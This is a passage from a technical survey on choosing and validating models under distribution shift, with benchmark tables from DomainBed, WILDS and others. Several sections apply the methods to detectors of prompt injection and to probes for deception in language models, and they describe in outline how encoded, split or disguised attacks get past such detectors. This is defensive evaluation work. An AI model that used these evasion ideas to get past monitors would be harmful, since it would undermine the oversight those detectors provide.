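| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS, photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home, everyday objects in four styles | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at four camera locations | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
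| DomainNet, objects in six styles | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

For plain training, leaving a domain out never beat source validation, but most of the difference comes from the coloured digits. Without that dataset, source validation averages 69.5, leaving a domain out averages 68.7 and the oracle averages 70.7, so the gap between the first two shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Some other algorithms did better on particular datasets when selection left a domain out.

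On Terra Incognita, oracle selection yielded networks 5.5 points better than selection by source validation. The random search had produced good candidates, but neither of the selection procedures that lacked target data identified them.

### Why leaving a domain out failed on coloured digits

The figure of 34.2 is an average over three target domains, where colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The calculation in the previous section covers only the 10% domain, where source validation and leave-one-domain-out validation both select a network that predicts the label from colour and scores about 10%.

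The two procedures differ on the other targets. For example, when the 90% domain is hidden, the sources are the 80% and 10% domains. In the pooled sources, colour agrees with the label 45% of the time and is nearly useless, so a well-trained network learns shape and scores about 75% on the target. But leave-one-domain-out validation trains each network on a single source, where colour is still the best predictor. A network that learns to follow colour in the 80% domain scores 10% on the 10% domain, and one that learns the opposite rule in the 10% domain scores 20% on the 80% domain, for an average of 15%. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% by guessing, so leave-one-domain-out validation selects a setting under which networks barely learn. A new network trained with that setting also ends up near 50% on the target.

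| Hidden domain | Colour agreement in the pooled sources | Expected accuracy with source validation | Expected accuracy leaving a domain out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The expected averages are close to the 52.0 and 34.2 that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured, so this is probably the main explanation. The procedure judged each setting on networks trained on one domain, then used the chosen setting to train on two. Here, adding the second domain made colour useless. With 20 source domains, leaving one out would change the training data much less.

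Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label, averaged 70.2% on this dataset with oracle selection. With source validation it scored 51.8%, slightly below plain training. Shape alone gives at most 75%, so the oracle average implies that some of its networks scored at least 60% on the reversed domain. The method could produce networks that mostly ignored colour, but selecting them required labelled target data.

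### Why WILDS found no such loss

*WILDS* sets aside whole domains for validation, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. It uses the score on these domains to choose both the epoch and the hyperparameters, and compares this with choosing hyperparameters on held-out source data. The table shows target scores for plain training, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

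| Task and score | Source validation | Held-out-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife at new cameras, F1 averaged over species | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Land use from satellite images, worst-region accuracy | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| Wealth from satellite images, worst correlation of urban and rural areas | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
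| Sentiment of product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Code completion, accuracy | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

Held-out-domain validation was never worse and was better on three tasks, but none of the three gains is conclusive. Even the 4.5-point gain on the tumour task, from ten runs, is less than two standard errors of the difference. On that task, accuracy on the source hospitals fell from 98.7% to 93.2%, which matters if those hospitals will also use the model.

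The comparison also leaves out the effect of withholding the validation domains from training. Both columns come from networks trained on the same domains, but a developer who relied on source validation could have added the validation domains to the training data. The extra data might have helped more than the better selection.

One possible reason for the difference from DomainBed is the number of domains. If domains are draws from a distribution, the relevant sample size is the number of held-out domains, however many images each contains. If we apply Seldin's bound with each domain as one observation, 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.0 with three held-out domains, which is too wide to constrain an error rate between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.31 with 32 domains and 0.05 with 1,000. The bound is pessimistic because real domains usually vary less than it allows for, but three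 domains are still a weak basis for choosing among 20 settings.

The gain from held-out-domain validation does not consistently grow with the number of domains. On wildlife photographs, this method gained 1.2 points on the dataset in *WILDS*, which has 243 training cameras and 32 validation cameras, but leaving one location out lost a point on Terra Incognita, which has four. The scores and procedures also differ, so the number of cameras may not be the reason. Across the other tasks, the largest gain came on a dataset with only five hospitals, and there was none on reviews by 2,586 users or code from 8,421 repositories. On those last two tasks, source validation may already have picked nearly the best candidate.

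Similarity between the held-out domain and the target fits the results better. *WILDS* assigned cameras to training, validation and test at random, so the validation cameras resemble the test cameras as closely as the assumption requires. In PACS, a developer whose model will be tested on sketches has to validate on photographs, art and cartoons, and holding out a domain for validation lost 2.4 points. In the coloured digits, the held-out source can have the opposite colour rule. These benchmarks did not vary similarity while keeping everything else fixed, so this is an inference from a few datasets.

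The procedures also differ: *WILDS* tests the network that got the best validation score, while DomainBed discards the networks it scored and tests a different one. Keeping a fixed set of validation domains avoids that mismatch and allows early stopping on them, but those domains are never used for training.

### Withholding datasets and attack types

For a detector of malicious prompts, a domain can be a dataset or a type of attack. Fomin trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on 17 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Fomin measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one.

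In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, each random fifth of the prompts serves once as the test part. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996, while leaving out one whole dataset at a time gave 0.912. The order of the language models changed too:

| Language model | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, leaving one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
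| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The four models score almost the same in cross-validation, with Llama last. On unseen datasets, Llama is a close second, well ahead of both Qwen models. Cross-validation would give a developer little basis for choosing among them, and the small differences would rank Llama too low.

Fomin used the split mainly to report performance and fixed the classifiers' settings in advance, with one exception. For the comparison of language models, Fomin chose the probe's layer and token position by accuracy on the left-out datasets. Choosing and scoring on the same datasets inflates the AUCs in the right-hand column, but probably only slightly. On Llama, accuracy was 82.3% at the best layer and 81.8% at the default one.

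The best token position for reading activations differed between datasets. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the last token before the model's reply gave 65% accuracy, against 43% for the last token of the user's message. On LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails, the last token before the reply gave 29%, against 71% for the last token of the user's message. A developer who held out only one of these datasets would choose a position that works badly on the other.

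HarmBench and LLMail contain only malicious prompts, so a detector that flags everything scores 100% on them. Anyone selecting a model on such single-label datasets has to combine them with benign ones, for example by pooling the predictions, as Fomin did for the overall AUC.

A developer who wants to choose a model and also report an unbiased score has to hold out two datasets at a time, one for choosing and one for reporting. With 17 datasets there are 136 such pairs, so each candidate configuration must be trained 136 times, and each of the 17 selected configurations then needs a final training run. This is feasible for Fomin's logistic regressions, which take minutes per dataset left out, but it could require too much compute for a fine-tuned language model.

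*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) used 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories and excluded three types of attack from training: instructions in an encoding such as base64, instructions split into pieces that the model has to reassemble, and attacks in other languages. The classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of its training pool and 75.5% on the test set with the withheld types. About 70% of the prompts in that random tenth shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, so a high score on it was easy to get.

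The 75.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because labeling every prompt malicious would score 66.0%. In a repeated set of runs, the classifier detected 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. An average over withheld types can therefore hide very poor detection of one of them.

Akhi fixed the training length at two epochs and the other settings in advance, so it used the split only to report results. The split would have been a poor basis for choosing a model size. The smallest of three versions beat the largest by 4.9 points (80.4% to 75.5%), but the smallest version's score had a standard deviation of 10.2 points over three runs. The random split would have been even worse, because scores on it had already reached 100% and left no room to identify a better model.

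A further experiment shows that held-out attacks can favour the wrong model even without that noise. Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on the remaining attacks of those types plus all the benign prompts. But none of those benign prompts was encoded or split, and on new harmless encoded prompts, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The classifier had learned to treat the encoding itself as an attack. To catch this, the validation set needs harmless prompts in the same unusual forms as the withheld attacks.

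### Choosing a model on outside data

Macko (2025), in *mdok of KInIT*, used outside data to choose between models. Macko entered the mdok system in a shared task on detecting AI-generated text, in which the organisers tested detectors on disguised and otherwise unfamiliar texts. Macko fine-tuned five language models on the official training set and compared them on the official validation set and on MIX2k, a mixture of 18 other labelled datasets with texts from 75 generators in seven languages. Each score is the average of five measures, and a perfect score is 1.

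| Language model | Official validation set | MIX2k |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9996 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9996 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9994 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9991 | 0.514 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.9981 | 0.588 |

Selecting on source validation would have meant picking one of the first two, and one of those was the worst on MIX2k. Macko picked Qwen3-14B. For the final system, Macko added the official validation set to the training data, replaced some letters with look-alikes in a small portion of the texts, and chose the checkpoint on MIX2k alone. The final system scored 0.696 on MIX2k, which is somewhat optimistic because Macko used the same data to choose the checkpoint.

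This comparison shows that the two ways of choosing disagree and that the official validation set could hardly distinguish the models. It doesn't show that MIX2k chose better, which would require testing both choices on a third dataset. Macko wrote the description before the organisers released the results for this part of the task, and the description includes no source-selected entry for comparison.

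The system won first place in a different part of the task, which required distinguishing six classes of human and AI collaboration. It scored 64.5% average recall across the classes, and the runner-up scored 61.7%. The rules for that part forbade additional training data, and Macko validated on a balanced sample of the task's own data, so the win is not evidence for using outside data to choose a model.

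In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they selected a detector for commercial use. Their probes read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers deliberately made the validation data differ from the test data. For example, ordinary harmless prompts were about coding in the test data and other subjects in the validation data. Several test conditions, including very long prompts and jailbreaks, were missing from the validation data.

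For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. They also used the validation data to set the threshold for flagging. Choosing the copy with the lowest validation loss instead of the median one reduced the test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, and by 0.003 for the median design. Selecting on validation data that differed from the test data therefore helped slightly but missed most of the possible gain, since the best copy on the test data was often much better than the selected one.

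The choice of design mattered more. The median copy of the best design had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the simplest. But the validation data lacked the prompts on which the designs differed most. In short prompts, a standard attention probe, which gives more weight to some tokens than others, missed 10.0% of attacks, and the design the team selected missed 8.6%. In long prompts, the attention probe missed 87.9% and the selected design 3.0%. Kramár and colleagues picked that design for their further experiments after comparing test results, and passed over a variant with slightly lower test error because its error bars were much larger. This was oracle selection among designs, and the paper describes it openly.

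### Worst-group and worst-class accuracy

If the target contains the same groups as the source in unknown proportions, developers can select by worst-group accuracy. They compute accuracy separately for each group in the validation set and keep the model whose lowest group accuracy is highest. When only the proportions change, the target loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when the target consists entirely of that group. Minimising the worst-group loss therefore minimises the highest loss that any mix of the groups could cause.

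In the earlier example of English and non-English text, selecting by worst-group error gives candidate B, whose worst-group error is 10%, against 30% for candidate A. Compared with A, B's overall error is up to three percentage points higher if the target is almost all English, and up to 20 points lower if it is almost all in other languages.

Computing this score requires group labels in the validation set, which developers often lack. They can then use worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one class, which requires only the ordinary labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare such scores for deciding when to stop training. Their benchmark has 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models. For six of the datasets, they report how much worst-group test accuracy each stopping rule loses relative to an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the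 highest worst-group accuracy:

| Score used for stopping | Loss on CelebA, photographs of faces | Loss on CheXpert, chest X-rays | Average loss on six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 points | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Overall AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

The difference between the first and last rows is large, and the improvement requires only computing another score. A model that nearly always predicts the common class can still have high overall accuracy, and the groups it neglects are then mostly in the rare class. The choice of score hardly mattered on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs without a marked class imbalance, where the loss was 1.5 points with worst-class accuracy and 1.9 with overall accuracy.

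Worst-class accuracy is a good substitute only if the neglected group is a large part of its class. Suppose a validation set has 900 benign and 100 malicious prompts, and 50 of the malicious ones are not in English. A detector that misses 30 of those 50 and makes no other mistakes has an overall accuracy of 97%, but its worst-class accuracy is only 70%. If only five of the malicious prompts are not in English and the detector misses three, its worst-class accuracy is 97%, even though it misses 60% of that group.

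Neither score can account for a group that is missing from the validation set. Yang and colleagues also found that none of the algorithms did much better than plain training when the target contained groups absent from the training data. On some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, which is the share of correct predictions for the class where that share is lowest. For a prompt detector, low precision on malicious prompts means that many of its alarms are false.

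### Leakage from the target

All these comparisons become meaningless if selection uses undisclosed information about the target. This happens most directly when researchers tune on the test domain without reporting it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate how much this raises accuracy in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They took two datasets with six domains each, trained on three domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the groups. Choosing hyperparameters separately for each test domain, using that domain's labels, raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over source validation.

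These gains are small, but so are the differences between methods. In DomainBed, no algorithm's average beat plain training by more than one point under the same selection procedure. Undeclared oracle selection would be far more misleading on the coloured digits, where comparing invariant risk minimisation's oracle score of 70.2 with plain training's source-validated score of 52.0 suggests an 18-point advantage. Invariant risk minimisation has no advantage there when both methods use source validation.

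Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model on several domains, because a single setting cannot suit them all. When they required one choice for all three test domains, the advantage of oracle selection shrank by 35% to 79%.

Leakage can also happen before selection begins. A researcher may search a narrow range of hyperparameters because earlier runs in that range did well on the target. Source validation then chooses only among candidates already filtered using target results, yet the researcher can truthfully report using source validation. Yu and colleagues point out that DomainBed's rules do not prevent this, though they do not measure how much it matters. Changing the range is legitimate if the reason comes from the source data. Yu and colleagues changed it for one algorithm because its training loss would not decrease otherwise.

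An openly reported oracle can be useful, as in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026). They trained probes to detect deception by the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations under an instruction to be honest from activations under an instruction to deceive. The wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, so selecting a probe was mainly a matter of choosing the wording.

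With the standard wording, the average AUC over ten evaluation datasets was 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues chose a single probe by its performance on 50 examples from each of three of these datasets, and excluded those examples from testing. This universal probe reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When they instead chose the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, the average was 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard wording.

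The gap of 0.076 between these results includes more than selection regret. The oracle could use a different probe for each dataset, which no single choice can match. It also chose and scored probes on the same examples, so part of its gain is luck. To check how much, Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of each dataset and ranked the probes again on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choices mostly reflected real differences between probes. Knowing the kind of deception in advance helped, but did not reliably identify the best probe. On test data generated for 16 known kinds of deception, the probe aimed at the right kind beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the best three in only eight.

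Pretraining is a less obvious source of leakage. Most networks in such benchmarks start from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains labelled photographs of many of the same objects as the test domains. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer, which relies more on the pretrained features. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave higher target accuracy (67.9%) than fine-tuning the whole network (65.5%). On PACS, the two were about equal when the target was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%). When the target was sketches, training only the last layer scored 45.9%, and fine-tuning the whole network scored 77.1%. They conclude that success on photographs often comes from ImageNet rather than from generalising across the source domains. However, they acknowledge that fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features, so the comparison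 does not prove leakage in every case.

It makes sense for a developer to use pretraining that covers the target domain, but validation can mislead if pretraining covers the validation domain and not the deployment domain. The same applies to attacks. Akhi tested a published detector, ProtectAI v2, on the split with attack types that were withheld only from Akhi's own classifier. ProtectAI v2 scored 93.6% and detected all 300 encoded attacks, while Akhi's classifier caught fewer than a fifth of them. Akhi attributes the difference to the wider range of attacks in ProtectAI's training data. But ProtectAI v2 detected only 36.7% of 60 human-written injections from another public dataset.

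## Selecting with unlabelled test inputs

When no labelled domain closely resembles the target, developers may still have unlabelled inputs from the target, such as a log of recent prompts or a batch of scans from a new hospital. They can use these inputs to reweight the source validation set, to check how often the candidates agree, or to score each candidate's outputs directly.

### Weighting the validation losses

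Let p_source(x) and p_target(x) be the probabilities of an input x in the two distributions, and ℓ(h, x) the expected loss of model h on that input. The target loss is

T(h) = Σ p_target(x) ℓ(h, x) = Σ p_source(x) w(x) ℓ(h, x), where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

The last sum is an average over the source distribution, so we can estimate it from labelled source examples by multiplying each validation loss by w(x) before averaging. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) proves that this makes cross-validation almost unbiased for any loss function, model or training method.

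The proof has two premises. Labels must depend on inputs in the same way in both distributions, as in covariate shift, because otherwise ℓ(h, x) would differ between the two sums. The source must also cover the target, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can occur in the source, because otherwise the ratio divides by zero.

Suppose a validation set is 90% type A and 10% type B, such as English and non-English prompts, and logged inputs from the target are half type A and half type B. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for type A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for type B.

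| | Error on A | Error on B | Plain validation | Weighted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 21% |
| Model 2 | 6% | 20% | 7.4% | 13% |

A developer using plain validation would choose model 1, but one using weighted validation would choose model 2, which is the right choice if each model's error rate on each type of prompt stays the same. For the weighting, the developer only has to recognise the type of each logged prompt, not label it as malicious or benign.

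Weighting makes the score noisier, because a few examples dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this effect. With 90 examples of type A and 10 of type B, it is 100² / 277.8 = 36, so the weighted score is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 36 target examples. A margin that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, like the one in Seldin's bound, becomes two thirds wider.

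Most of the noise comes from the ten type B examples. A mistake on one of them adds 5 points to a model's weighted error, compared with about half a point for a mistake on type A. Two extra type B mistakes by Model 2 would therefore erase its 8-point lead. If the models err independently, weighted validation picks the wrong model in about 21% of such samples, while plain validation does so in most of them. With 1,000 examples, weighted validation picks the wrong model less than 1% of the time, but plain validation picks it even more often than before.

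Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method on a regression with a single input variable. The training inputs were centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test inputs on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. They used 150 training examples and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Choosing the hyperparameter by weighted validation gave an average test error of 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best possible choice, while plain validation gave 0.356. These results used the exact training and test input densities, but estimating them, with 100 unlabelled inputs for the test density, made the errors only slightly larger.

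### Deep embedded validation

Estimating the ratio is much harder for images or text. One could estimate the two densities separately and divide, but Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, call this approach naive. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives x a probability q of coming from the target, then

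w(x) = (n_source / n_target) · q / (1 − q),

where n_source and n_target are the numbers of inputs it trained on. With equal numbers, q = 0.8 gives a weight of 4 and q = 0.999 gives 999. If the classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, a handful of source examples may get enormous weights and the rest almost none.

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You et al., 2019) reduces this problem by computing the weights from each candidate's learned features instead of the raw inputs. Its method, deep embedded validation, is for unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a model trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs together. This training usually makes the two domains' features more alike, so the weights vary less. For each candidate, a small classifier learns to separate source training features from target features, and its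 outputs give the weights for the source validation examples.

Deep embedded validation also corrects for chance variation in the weights, whose expected value is 1. In the example above, suppose the 100 validation examples include 15 of type B, so the mean weight is 1.22. If model 1 still errs on 2% of A and 40% of B, its weighted error is 31% instead of 21%. The method estimates how the weighted loss varies with the weight and subtracts the part caused by the mean weight exceeding 1, which brings the estimate back to 21%. The correction cannot remove noise in the error rate within type B.

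The first results were very good. The table gives target accuracy in per cent for three adaptation methods, each tested on a different dataset. The results in the importance-weighting column use features from a fixed pretrained network.

| Dataset | Source validation | Importance weighting | Deep embedded validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, rendered objects to photographs | 66.4 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
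| Office-31, office objects from three kinds of image | 82.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Digits from three collections | 85.2 | not tested | 94.2 | 94.5 |

On VisDA, importance weighting did worse than ignoring the shift. You et al. attribute this to unstable weights, since rendered images and photographs are far apart in the pretrained features.

With learned features, the first premise becomes that labels depend on the *features* in the same way in both domains, which can fail even when the premise holds for the inputs. Suppose model 1's features do not separate type A from type B. The classifier then cannot separate source from target, every weight is 1, and model 1's estimated error is the unweighted 5.8%. If model 2's features do separate the types, its estimate is 13%, and the method picks the wrong model. A candidate can therefore look better because its features discard the information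 that reveals the shift.

### Agreement between models

Importance weighting is meant to correct the source score. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead tests whether the source score already ranks the candidates reliably. The test uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction, which can be measured without labels.

The developer measures how often each pair of candidates agrees on source validation inputs and on target inputs, applies the probit transform to these rates, and fits a line. Across the shifts that Baek and colleagues studied, agreement lay close to a line when, and only when, accuracy did. A developer can therefore use agreement to check whether accuracy lies close to a line without target labels. The table compares R² for the agreement and accuracy lines.

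| Target | Accuracy (needs labels) | Agreement (needs none) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife at new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

For neural networks, the two lines also had nearly the same slope a and intercept b when the fit was good. The developer can therefore estimate target accuracy from

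Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

using the a and b of the agreement line. For fog, these were 0.870 and −0.239. A model with 95% source accuracy then has an estimated target accuracy of 88.3%, while the line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.4%. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the slopes and intercepts did not match.

This estimate never changes which model a developer selects, because a rising line preserves the order of source accuracies. A second version, ALine-D, can change it. For models h and h′, write z for the average of their two probit-transformed accuracies. Then

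z_target = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · [z_source − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)].

Each pair of models gives one such equation, and three or more models give enough equations to solve for each model's target accuracy by least squares. The average error of these estimates was 1.3 points on the satellite images and 5.5 on the tumours. Even an error of one or two points can be larger than the differences among the best candidates.

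The method also works on checkpoints from one training run, which makes it relevant to early stopping. Its average error in this setting was 2.2 points on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

A poor fit is a reason not to rely on source accuracy, but it does not identify a better model. A good fit can also mislead, because agreement does not depend on the labels. If every candidate for the coloured digits classifies by colour, the candidates agree almost perfectly on both source and reversed images, so agreement barely changes while accuracy falls from 85% to 10%.

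### Confidence and cluster scores

The developer can also score each candidate by its own outputs on the target inputs. The simplest confidence score is entropy, −Σ p log p over the predicted class probabilities, averaged over inputs. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so the developer keeps the candidate with the lowest average. A detector that gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06, and one that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50. The developer would keep the first detector even if it were wrong on a new kind of attack and the second were right.

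Cluster scores are based on the idea that inputs of the same class should lie close together. The V-measure compares the classes that a model predicts for the target inputs with the clusters that its features form, and is highest when the two groupings coincide. A detector can score perfectly even if it places every encoded attack among the benign prompts and labels them all benign. The score also stays the same if we swap the names of the two classes, so a detector that is always wrong gets the same score as one that is always right.

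*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) reports an extreme failure of selection by entropy. The adaptation method was Tent, which updates a model on each batch of test inputs to lower the entropy of its predictions. On Office-Home, selecting by entropy chose versions with an average accuracy of 2.4%, although the candidates included the unadapted model, which scored 57.0%. Tent had made the model more confident but much less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions, the same combination reached 83.2%, compared with 70.6% for the unadapted model and 84.8% for the oracle. Good results on artificial corruptions therefore did not guarantee that entropy would work under a change of image style.

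### Comparisons with source validation and the oracle

In their main experiment, Ericsson and colleagues compared 15 selection criteria over six adaptation methods and 21 shifts between image domains. For each method and shift, they trained with 10 hyperparameter settings and saved 20 checkpoints per run. The table shows some of the results.

| Criterion | Average target accuracy of the chosen model | Rank correlation with target accuracy |
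|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 66.3% | 0.65 |
| Source accuracy | 65.6% | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 62.1% | 0.30 |
| Silhouette score | 50.0% | 0.01 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5% | −0.15 |
| Oracle | 69.9% | |

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed soft neighbourhood density, which rewards a model for giving similar outputs to groups of neighbouring target inputs. Selecting by V-measure beat selecting by source accuracy by only 0.7 points, whereas the oracle beat it by 4.3. That gain also depends on knowing in advance to use the V-measure rather than one of the cluster scores that did far worse. Even a model trained only on source data, without adaptation, averaged 63.5%, more than the models selected by entropy.

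More recent work has not found a reliably better criterion. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on neural networks that approximate engineering simulations of, for example, a hot metal slab deforming. The parameters of a new design are easy to list, but running the simulation to get its label takes a lot of computation. The study compared importance weighting, deep embedded validation, source validation and oracle selection over 1,508 training runs.

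No selection strategy was consistently best. For each of 13 combinations of task and network, Setinek and colleagues report the pair of adaptation method and practical selection strategy with the lowest target error. The strategy in that pair was source validation six times, importance weighting four times and deep embedded validation three times. These pairs were often close to the oracle. On the slab task, for example, the lowest normalised error was 0.199, against 0.195 for the oracle. But a developer without target labels could not have chosen the pairs this way.

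Their design also violates importance weighting's assumption that the source distribution covers the target inputs, because it splits each task's parameter range into separate source and target regions. Learned features may still overlap, but the proof for raw inputs no longer applies, and there is little reason to expect importance weighting to beat source validation consistently.

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tuned every model on source data only, which makes their study a useful comparison. They used seven datasets and models that predict a range for a quantity, such as the strength of concrete. For eight methods, they tested whether an improvement in the source validation score predicted an improvement on test data.

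| Test data | Rank correlation of the two improvements | Tuned model beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the source | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift, with overlap | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under soft shift, source validation worked about as well as it did without shift. Importance weights are best justified in this setting, so weighting may help less than one would expect. Under hard shift, source validation was no better than chance. Five of the seven hard-shift targets lay entirely outside the source range, where the weights are undefined. In the other two, the relation between inputs and outputs changed, which weighting cannot correct. Lawal and colleagues did not test weighted selection, but their results suggest that weighting often cannot correct the shifts that make source validation fail.

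They did use estimated weights to adjust prediction ranges, and those results show that the effective sample size is a poor test of coverage. For the heating needs of buildings, it was only 12 under soft shift, when source and target overlapped, but 47 under hard shift, when every target building had more window area than any source building. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread over source examples, and the weights can be even when none of those examples resembles the target.

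The target inputs gave a better warning. The adjusted method includes the weight of each new input in its calculation and gives no finite range when that weight is too large. On the five datasets without overlap, it gave no finite range for 98% of target inputs on average. Before weighted validation, a developer can similarly check for target inputs that the classifier separates from the source data with near certainty.

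### Adversarial inputs

An attacker who disguises a malicious prompt usually leaves its correct label unchanged, so the first premise of importance weighting can hold. The coverage premise fails if the source contains no examples of the disguise. Suppose 60% of target prompts are attacks in an encoding that never occurs in the source, and a detector errs on 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Its target error is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%. The target-to-source density ratio is undefined for the encoded attacks, but the calculation produces no error message because it evaluates the weights only at source examples. With exact weights for the other prompts, the estimated error is 0.4 × 5% = 2%. If the developer rescales the weights to average 1, the estimate is 5%.

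If the source contained a few encoded prompts, the ratio would be finite but very large. If they make up one in 10,000 source prompts and half of the target prompts, each has a weight of 5,000. A validation set of 10,000 source prompts would contain about one of them, and that prompt would carry about half the total weight in every candidate's score. The effective sample size would be about 4.

Deep embedded validation may only hide the problem. An attack can get past a detector by giving a malicious prompt features like those of benign prompts. The source then appears to cover the target in feature space and the weights are moderate, but prompts with those features are now much more likely to be malicious. The method assumes that this probability has not changed, so it underestimates the error of the detector that the attack defeats.

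Attacks can make both agreement and confidence misleading. Candidates still agree when an attack fools them in the same way, and a detector's entropy falls when an attack makes it more certain of the wrong answer. Baek and colleagues mainly studied re-collected datasets, artificial corruptions and changes of time or place. These shifts involve no attacker who chooses inputs to cause errors, so the study gives little evidence about agreement under attack.

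Labelling a small part of the prompt log avoids the need to infer errors from outputs. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) call existing label-free methods "unreliable" and propose a way to choose which inputs to label. Their method, CODA, first estimates each candidate's error rates by class, using the candidates' combined prediction on each input as a provisional label. It then repeatedly asks an expert to label the input whose label it expects will most reduce uncertainty about which candidate is best.

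Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 selection tasks in vision and language. It found a model within one percentage point of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels in over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. A detector's developer might need more labels, because an attack that fools most of the candidates would also make the provisional labels wrong. Collected labels can correct that mistake, but only for attacks already in the log.

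## Selecting and stopping without validation data

A developer may have no domain to hold out and no inputs from the target, or may want to train on every labelled example. Selection and stopping rules can then use the gradients from the training run, the model's predictions on the training set, and the shape of the loss around the final weights. Most of these rules are designed to find the model with the lowest source loss, so applying them to a shifted target requires a further assumption.

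### Stopping when the gradient is mostly noise

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight in the network, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill. Because the training set is a finite sample, its gradient differs from the true gradient, which is that of the expected loss on the source distribution. The training gradient is usually still nonzero at the weights that minimise the expected loss, where the true gradient is zero, so training further from there fits noise in the sample.

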